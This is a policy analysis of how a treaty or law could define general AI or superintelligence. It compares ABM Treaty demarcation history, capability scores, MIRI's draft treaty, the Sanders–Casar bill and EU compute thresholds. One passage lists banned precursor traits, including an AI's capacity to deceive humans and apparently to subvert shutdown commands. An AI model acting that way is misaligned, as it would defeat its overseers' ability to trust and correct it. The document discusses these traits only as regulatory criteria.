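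In 1972 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told the Senate in a written answer about lasers that the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems but did not restrict fixed lasers on land. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty partly because it would prevent tests of a laser in space. Sofaer first claimed that the Senate record supported him, then withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. By May 1987 he was relying on the text and the negotiating history, and acknowledged that some of Nixon's officials had implied the narrow reading. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, relied heavily on the Senate record to reach the opposite conclusion (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*).

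The narrow reading has the better case on all three. Supporters of the broad reading also gave reasons that had little to do with what the parties had agreed. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* warned that the narrow reading would block most of the essential SDI projects, including realistic space tests of sensors for tracking rockets and warheads. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which summarises a study by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, presents the broad reading as a way to allow SDI to be developed and tested in response to a "grave Soviet threat". Reagan said at a press conference, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, that as SDI progressed his administration had realised the narrow interpretation could "interfere with and set us back".

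The United States reinterpreted a definition to protect a programme it valued while accusing the Soviet Union of abusing an exemption in the same treaty. It announced its new reading openly and defended it before Congress, whereas the Soviet Union gave a false account of what it was building. But the American change could have done more damage, because it would have removed a whole class of weapons from the ban on testing in space.

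In practice the administration kept its tests within what it considered the narrow reading. Congress made that compulsory in late 1987 by refusing to fund anything beyond it. In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to remove the equipment from the radar near Krasnoyarsk if the United States returned to the narrow reading, and until September 1989 it refused to complete START without an agreement on the subject.

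### Separating regional from strategic defences

The ABM Treaty did not restrict defences against shorter-range missiles, which the Americans called theatre missile defences, but it prohibited giving them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing them "in an ABM mode". It defined neither phrase. The two sides adopted a definition of the second in 1978, but it is still secret.

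This became a practical problem after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 and the United States began to plan better defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains how the old categories overlapped. In 1972 the parties had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km as strategic. By the 1990s China had a regional missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 km. A system designed to stop the CSS-2 might therefore count as a strategic defence, even if it could do little against a modern intercontinental missile.

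The Clinton administration proposed that the treaty cover only interceptors with a demonstrated ability to destroy targets moving faster than 5 km per second. The CSS-2 reportedly reaches about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km per second.

Russia wanted the definition to cover what an interceptor could do, even if that capability had never been demonstrated. It proposed setting the dividing line for target speed at 3 km per second and treating any interceptor faster than that as strategic. The U.S. Army's main new interceptor, at about 2.8 km per second, would have stayed below the limit, but two designs the Navy was considering, at 4 to 4.8 km per second, would have exceeded it. Russia's concern was reasonable, since a fast interceptor might work against strategic missiles even if its owner had carefully avoided testing it against them.

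The two sides compromised in September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones.

| | Interceptor no faster than 3 km/s | Interceptor faster than 3 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed of test target | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum range of test target | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Basing in space | Not applicable, because all space-based interceptors count as faster | Banned |
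| Does it comply with the ABM Treaty? | Yes, if its tests stay within these limits | Each country decides for itself |

The two limits on targets are consistent, since a missile fired 3,500 km along its most efficient path reaches roughly 5 km per second. The treaty also had a type rule: if a state tested a missile even once against a ballistic target, the missile would count as an interceptor in all its launches, so the state could not describe suspicious flights as air-defence tests.

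For slower systems, the agreement greatly improved on the original wording by replacing an undefined capability with numbers that the parties could measure during tests. But most of the argument had been about faster systems, and for those the agreement left each party to decide whether its own complied. The agreement also relied on declared purpose, with the parties stating that they would not deploy these defences for use against each other and that the defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces.

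The agreement never took effect. Some Republicans in Congress feared that the United States would hold back its defences to avoid arguments with Russia, and others wanted to end the ABM Treaty altogether. Bill Clinton planned to submit the agreement to the Senate once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a treaty on offensive weapons. It did so in April 2000, but Clinton left office without submitting the agreement. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, so nobody learned whether the agreement's numerical limits would have prevented disputes.

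### Checking a stated purpose

The Soviet account of the radar near Krasnoyarsk failed because a radar's purpose affects how it is built. An early-warning radar has to face the direction of attack and point towards the horizon, and a satellite can photograph both features. Agreed Statement F could have exempted a space-tracking radar only if its orientation or design differed from that of the owner's early-warning radars. It could also have required the owner to announce the radar before construction, when the plan would have been easy to change.

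When the outside of a building reveals little, other states need to inspect the inside. For years the Pentagon believed that a Soviet laser at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan could attack satellites. The suspicion was reasonable, because the building used five megawatts of electricity and had a large mirror for directing a beam. When the Soviet government let American visitors inspect it in July 1989, they found a 20-kilowatt laser, about a hundredth as powerful as the largest American one, and a second laser that was weaker still. Soviet scientists said they used the site to track aircraft and had tried, so far without success, to track satellites.

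Both this visit and the one near Krasnoyarsk required a Soviet invitation, which came only after years of accusations. An exemption based on purpose is much safer if it comes with a right to inspect, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which permits many toxic chemicals for peaceful uses. Inspectors also need to be able to return, because equipment can be changed after a visit. Access would matter even more for a defence exemption in an AI treaty, because satellite photographs can show a radar's antenna but not whether a model declared to be for logistics has another use.

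## General AI defined by breadth and ability

A model may be able to do things beyond the purpose its owner declares, so most people who want to restrict general AI would classify systems by ability. The SALT II negotiators tried this with bombers and never agreed on the criteria, even though the bombers they were comparing all had much the same mission. A general model may be good at hundreds of tasks. An AI treaty would have to specify which tasks count, how many the model must do well, which people to compare it with, and how testers should run it.

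LawAI sorts existing definitions of advanced AI into four groups, by whether they describe a system's form, how developers reach it, its effects on society, or particular dangerous abilities. It also cites research finding that policymakers tend to define AI by comparison with humans, while AI researchers prefer to describe what the technology does. Courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge might not give "general AI" the meaning engineers intended.

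### Levels and scores

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed one of the best-known schemes for grading artificial general intelligence (AGI). It rates a system separately for performance and for generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so testers would compare a model's English prose with that of fluent, literate adults.

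Generality has only two grades. A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as narrow systems at the top level of performance, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging" in performance.

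Measuring breadth separately from performance would help a treaty that aims to permit powerful narrow tools, because a chess engine remains narrow however well it plays. But the scheme has five numbered levels of performance and no number for breadth, where the treaty would have to draw its line. Morris and colleagues require a given level on "most" cognitive tasks and leave the list of tasks to a future benchmark that others would keep updating.

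*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth numerically. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, drawing on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each domain consists of narrower abilities with sample tasks, some from existing benchmarks. The paper scores two OpenAI models.

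| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score can hide a serious weakness, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A system that scored 90 but earned no points for storing memories would be like a person with amnesia. For a treaty, it matters more that the total can also understate how dangerous a system is. The researchers chose to weight the ten domains equally, which does not mean that each contributes equally to the danger. A developer could build a military planning model that cannot process sound and lose almost nothing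 that a general staff wants. That model could score at most 90, so it would never reach a treaty threshold of 95.

The score also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already scored the full ten points for mathematics in 2025, because the standard is an educated adult, not a research mathematician. A later model that proved new theorems would score the same. The ceiling suits the scheme's purpose, which was to measure how close AI is to a human range of abilities, but it makes the score a poor basis for a rule about systems that surpass humans.

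### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre's definition adds a third property, autonomy. He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would regulate a system more tightly the more of these properties it has, with a separate limit on computing power. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A bill before the U.S. Senate, S. 2938, also includes autonomy, defining artificial superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to a summary on Congress Docket.

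Requiring all three properties leaves more room for useful products. A model that answers medical questions may be intelligent and fairly general, but it stays outside the class if it acts only when a doctor asks it a question. But autonomy often comes from ordinary software around the model. Without changing the model itself, a developer can put it in a loop that feeds its output back to it, lets it run programs and tells it to continue until it has finished the job. An inspector might find that a system has no autonomy, and its owner could add the loop the next day, much as Soviet crews could have refitted the Backfire's refuelling probe.

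### Superintelligence defined by what it could destroy

MIRI's draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence by ability rather than by the number of tasks a system can perform. Article II, in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, first defines AI broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the physical, social or cyber domains. It then defines artificial superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The article defines neither general nor narrow AI.

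*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernandez, 2025) makes a lawyer's objection to definitions of this kind, which is that regulation has to act before the harm. If a law prohibits whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can show that a system falls under it until extinction has occurred, when nobody can enforce it. Hernandez would instead prohibit specific precursors, such as the ability to replicate or to acquire resources, and make developers liable if their systems have them, regardless of intent.

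Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because MIRI's definition covers an AI that "could" destroy humanity and so applies before it has done so. But the objection raises an equally serious practical problem, because no one can safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity. Testers could check for some of the necessary abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, but failure would prove little, since the model might succeed with more time or better tools. SALT II had a milder version of this problem with cruise missiles, because a test flight could prove that a missile exceeded the range limit but not that it complied.

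The MIRI drafters' answer is to presume that any unauthorised development over the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. The prohibited "dangerous AI activities" also include earlier steps towards it. No government would therefore have to prove that a particular model could kill everyone. This works as a reply to Hernandez, but only because the limits, which are mostly on computing power, would settle nearly every case in place of the outcome definition. The definition would explain why the limits exist, and would matter again if someone found a way to build a dangerous system while staying under them.

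In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, TsviBT questioned how much the lack of a definition of AGI matters. Criminal law routinely works with vague terms. Hernandez replied that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Hernandez also expected a ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act, with fines that companies could treat as a business cost while they looked for gaps in the wording.

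Hernandez presents nuclear agreements as the model for precise thresholds, citing examples such as 8 kg of plutonium and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The first figure helps international inspectors plan their checks, and the second comes from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries, so neither is a treaty prohibition. Precise figures did not prevent the dispute over the SS-25, but the two governments at least knew what they were disagreeing about. They would not know that under a rule against anything that could end humanity.

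### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, uses almost every method at once. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of the most advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write the rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company. Sanders's office compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties address Hernandez's worry about fines, but they also make vague wording riskier for anyone who has to guess what it means.

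The wording of Sanders and Casar's proposed ban became narrower within three weeks. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the plan as announced, they proposed to ban any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that merely matches humans AGI, not superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The ban as announced could therefore have covered a product that OpenAI had just put on sale.

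*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A second, separate test covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is close to MIRI's definition and has the same problem with testing.

The meaning of "most domains" depends on where one domain ends and another begins, which someone has to decide. Suppose a model beats humans in five of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and speed. Five out of ten is not most, but if the new department treated storing and retrieving memories as a single domain, the same model would be ahead in five out of nine, and its developers could go to prison. Counting tasks instead of domains would give yet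 another answer.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and lists six. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the magazine Reason between them identify five:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to give "uplift", or practical help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
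- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands, which Sanders and Casar's summary also mentions as an example of a dangerous capability that the department would have to see removed.

None of the five traits requires breadth. A model that only found and exploited flaws in software would have the hacking trait, although it would be narrow AI by any ordinary standard. The list is easier to use than the main definition because a laboratory can test for each trait separately. But it doesn't separate narrow AI from general AI, and it would include some very narrow systems.

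#### Whether the bill covers systems already in use

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the precursor list would outlaw the models leading companies are developing now. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait, even for use inside a company, and would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In announcing the bill, its sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Schlangen notes that people could argue about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

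Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, concluded the opposite, that no product on the market met the bill's definition. But he and Schlangen were mostly discussing different clauses. Ganglani was discussing the definition of superintelligence, and thought the best language models still failed at tasks a competent intern could do, which underrates the models of late 2026. He was closer to Schlangen on the precursors, pointing out that even software that automatically chooses a model's training settings, which engineers have used for years, is a weak form of self-improvement.

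Schlangen has the better argument about the precursors, and the sponsors have not really denied it. They cited the abilities of existing models as a reason for the bill. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities as well as the destruction of superintelligence, so they seem to have expected some existing models to survive in an altered form. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That is a fair answer to anyone who fears for medical software, but it does not help a company whose general model already shows one of the traits, because the company would commit an offence by possessing the model while removing the trait.

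The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that he thought might attract some Republicans. It would target recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. S. 5493 uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the drafters of a shorter bill would have to write a definition.

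### Four systems under each definition

The definitions differ most over systems in the middle of the range. A protein-structure predictor works out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and a chess engine picks moves. A coding agent, usually built on a foundation model, writes, runs and corrects programs for hours without help. Another example is a model trained mainly for mathematics that can also write and plan.

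| System | *Levels of AGI* | Score out of 100 | Aguirre's three properties | MIRI's outcome test | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Superhuman, narrow | Near 0 | Intelligence | Outside, as it cannot plan | Fails the breadth test, but might give weapons "uplift" |
| Chess engine | Superhuman, narrow | Near 0 | Intelligence | Outside, as it plans only chess moves | Outside |
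| Coding agent | Narrow as a product, general as a model | That of the model it runs on | Autonomy and intelligence, with generality in dispute | No safe way to test | Breadth in dispute; probably banned for automating AI research |
| Mathematics model that can write and plan | General, at a level that depends on the choice of tasks | At most 10 points from mathematics | Generality and intelligence, with autonomy if it has tools | No safe way to test | Breadth in dispute; banned if it greatly speeds up AI research |

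Only the chess engine is easy to classify under every definition. Ganglani suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably count as superintelligence under the bill, because the catastrophe test does not require general ability. But that test requires the system to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and a design tool that waits for a biologist's instructions does neither. Such a tool is more likely to fall under the bill's weapons precursor, and a structure predictor might too. The design tool's developers would want to know how much help counts as "uplift".

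Whether the coding agent counts as general AI depends on whether the regulator tests the product or the model inside it. The EU's AI Act classifies the two separately. It defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how a company markets it. This rules out the simplest way to game the definition, which is to sell a general model under a narrow name. A product that runs on such a model counts as a general-purpose system only if it can itself serve a variety of purposes. Someone therefore has to decide whether an invoice-checking tool can still do the other things its model can.

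The mathematics model shows why intended use is a bad guide to breadth. Mathematics is one domain in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, but people use it in physics, code-breaking, engineering and the design of AI itself. A model also needs language to read a problem and planning to complete a long proof. Its developers could truthfully say they built it for one subject, but an inspector might find that it could also draft a supply plan well.

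### One model, two scores

Even if two governments agreed on the tasks and the threshold, they could get different results from the same model. A model's score depends both on its parameters, the numbers set by training, and on how it is tested. Testers choose how to word the instructions and present the problem, whether the model can run programs, keep notes or look things up, and how many attempts it gets. A model that loses track of a long puzzle may solve it if the surrounding software saves its notes after every step. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that aids like these can hide the lack of an ability, such as long-term memory. But the aided score may be the relevant one for a regulator worried about what the whole system can do.

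The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how large the difference can be. It puts the player in small, unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the benchmark was released in March, humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

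Suppose negotiators had agreed in March to treat any model scoring above 75 percent as general. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 would have counted as general AI on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra would not have. The adapted setup would have put Astra at the top of the scale. OpenAI could accurately have cited the standard result to a treaty inspector and the adapted result to its customers.

The threshold would also have lost much of its meaning in those eight months. In March, a score of 75 percent would have marked a system unlike any in existence. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, also rose, though more slowly, from 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Rising scores are evidence of real progress but weaker evidence of breadth, because once a test becomes famous, developers have reasons to prepare their models for that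 kind of problem.

A treaty could require testers to use the best instructions and tools anyone has found for a model. START I similarly required countries to demonstrate in flight at least as much throw-weight as they calculated a new missile could carry. A rocket's performance follows from physics that both sides understand, but nobody can yet calculate the most that a model could do with better instructions and tools. A model could be under the line when inspectors test it and over it a year later without further training. Under MIRI's draft, the improvement would not count as a new method of creating frontier models, because the definition excludes prompting and anything else that does not change a model's parameters.

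## General AI defined by computing power

A model's test score can change with its instructions and tools, and nobody knows the score until the model exists. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does not depend on either instructions or tools, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. A large training run also leaves physical traces because it needs thousands of specialised chips, and other governments can find the biggest data centres from their size and power use.

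Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, would rather limit what models can do. They limit compute instead, as "an available proxy", because no one can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, also use a compute threshold. The Commission thought it was not feasible to list the tasks that make a model general, and it calls the threshold an "imperfect proxy".

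### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the usual kind of large language model, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition). It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two examples show the scale, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

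- 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The larger model has ten times the parameters and is trained on 7.5 times the text, so its training takes 75 times the compute. The Commission also lets developers estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used.

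### Two models and four limits

MIRI's draft has one limit above which a developer needs approval and another above which training is illegal. The EU's limits determine which duties a provider has, and prohibit nothing. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the provider has to assess and reduce its dangers.

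| Limit (FLOP) | Effect of exceeding it | 70-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (MIRI's draft) | Training needs advance approval | Over | Over |
| 10²³ (EU guidelines) | Counts as general-purpose, with exceptions, if it generates language, or images or video from text | Over | Under |
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft) | Training prohibited | Over | Under |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Under | Under |

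The smaller model is so close to the EU's lower limit that the method of counting matters. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and adding 30 percent to the model's 8.4 × 10²² gives 1.09 × 10²³, which is over the limit. By comparison, the SALT II negotiators tried to separate old missiles from new ones by differences of 5 percent.

Scher and colleagues also limit the hardware that anyone may run without monitoring to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose this number to match the training limits. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on it would take more than twelve years.

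Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect would remain legal to run, however general they are. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. The draft therefore restricts only further training of these models, to 10²³ FLOP. In the EU, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

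For the 70-billion model, the draft would allow further training worth 1.6 percent of the original compute, while the EU's one-third rule would start to apply at 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 21 times the draft's limit. For the 7-billion model, the draft would allow further training that exceeds the original compute. A fixed limit is strictest on the largest models, which suits a treaty about superintelligence. But the draft applies the limit to each "run" and does not specify whether successive runs add up. SALT II avoided this moving-baseline problem by fixing a date. Inspectors could still refuse a second large run, since any run above 10²² FLOP needs their approval.

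### Who could exempt a narrow model

The limits in MIRI's draft apply to every kind of AI, so a very large narrow model would need a carve-out. The Coalition Technical Body could grant one for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out could let a developer exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

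The United States and China could each veto any carve-out, so Washington could hold up a Chinese medical model until Beijing accepted an American one. Exemptions might end up as bargains, much as the Tu-142's seems to have been. MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, instead required a two-thirds vote of a council of 15 states, so blocking a carve-out would take six votes if all 15 voted. For ordinary runs between the limits, the earlier version let a developer go ahead if the treaty's agency had not responded within 30 days, a deadline the agency could extend. The later version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

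Neither version includes a test for whether a system is narrow. "Medical technology" describes a field of use, so a large general model sold to hospitals could qualify. Scher and colleagues come closer to a test in their article on research, which restricts better methods for training "general-purpose AI systems" but permits work on specific applications that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". They define neither phrase and leave a division of the technical body to interpret both. Officials would have to decide what "general" means whenever someone asked for an exemption or proposed a new line of research.

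### Large narrow models and small general ones

Training compute is a poor measure of a model's breadth. The Commission's guidelines include examples of models that were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the EU's lower threshold, but are not general-purpose because they only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech.

The chess and weather models fail the guidelines' second condition because they don't generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gave language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The speech transcriber meets both conditions, since its output is text. The Commission excludes it solely because it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. Hard cases therefore depend on how broad the model's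 abilities are, which is the question the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

The estimates behind the 10²³ FLOP threshold show that compute is also only loosely related to model size. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight unnamed models. One had 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold. These figures do not show which model is more capable.

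The Commission's consultation paper had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of that paper with the guidelines. The Commission raised the figure to 10²³ because its examples below that level were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think the law should cover. That is a sensible reason to exempt them, but it is unrelated to how general they were. The higher figure still covered at least 201 models when the guidelines came out, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI reported in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

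A provider whose model exceeds the higher EU threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. These corrections are practical because a company whose model is wrongly presumed to pose a systemic risk only has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Under a prohibition, the developer of a harmless large model would need an exemption before training, so it could not use the finished model as evidence.

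### More ability from the same compute

Among language models built in similar ways, more compute does tend to bring more ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the relationship as

ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

The researchers estimated *k* from families of models that share a training recipe, then calculated *b* for each model. When *b* rises over time, newer recipes produce more ability from the same compute.

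A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, negotiators would have to cut a 10²⁴ limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four to keep it as strict as it was at signature. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

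Their main reply is to restrict research into more efficient training, as well as compute. They also set the limit slightly below the best models of 2025 to leave a margin, and they let the technical body change it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the limit depend on the research restrictions, which are worded much more vaguely.

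The EU's AI Act sets its higher threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that models above it match the most advanced ones, but developers now use so much compute that the threshold no longer singles those out. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. A fixed number can thus be too low to identify the leading models and still miss dangerous ones that fall below it.

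Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability. A developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model abilities that would have been hard to get from ordinary text. The Rosetta Stone paper left distilled models out of its main data for this reason, as the data was meant to capture how compute relates to ability in leading models.

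Suppose a developer distils the 70-billion model into the 7-billion one. The Commission does not count the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that trained the larger model. For the 10²³ threshold, the developer counts only the compute that directly adjusts the small model's parameters, which is still 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the developer must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including any data it discards. If the larger model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

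MIRI's definitions do not count the compute used to train the larger model either. The technical body could still leave distillation off its list of permitted techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

### Compute spent when people use a model

A trained model also uses compute each time it answers a question, and it often does better with more, because it can reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the thresholds in the AI Act ignore this, as did the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in an American executive order that has since been revoked. Ansari suggests, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, that a task requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training for a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ for one that reasons at length. The lower figure is the maximum that MIRI's draft would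 allow.

Ansari also argues that training compute does not determine capability among the leading models. Ansari is right if "determine" means that nothing else matters, but a proxy only has to be a useful guide. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add rules for how models are used.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining the two kinds of compute by adding the logarithm of training compute to the logarithm of compute at use, with a weight on each. This would probably track ability better. But users decide how long a model works on a problem, often months after training ends, so the combined number would lose the main advantage of training compute, which is that a regulator can know it in advance.

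Scher and colleagues answer that a treaty should stop training before anyone has a model that is dangerous to run. They accept that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would need much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That judgement now looks doubtful, because METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that some existing models may be past the point where a limit on training is enough. Scher and colleagues did warn that their design could become inadequate if governments waited.

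### Chips designed to fit the export rules

The clearest case so far of a company designing a product around an AI-related threshold followed the US restrictions of October 2022 on exports of advanced chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a performance score of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, which is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips.

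Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Within weeks, the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second and otherwise almost identical specifications (HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*). The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Nvidia had cut the interconnect speed of its China chips without changing their peak processing performance, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). An Nvidia spokesperson said publicly that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit (AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*).

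American officials concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. In October 2023 they dropped the interconnect limit and rewrote the test, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The new rule uses two measures:

- *Total processing performance* is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For the H100, 989 × 16 = 15,824.
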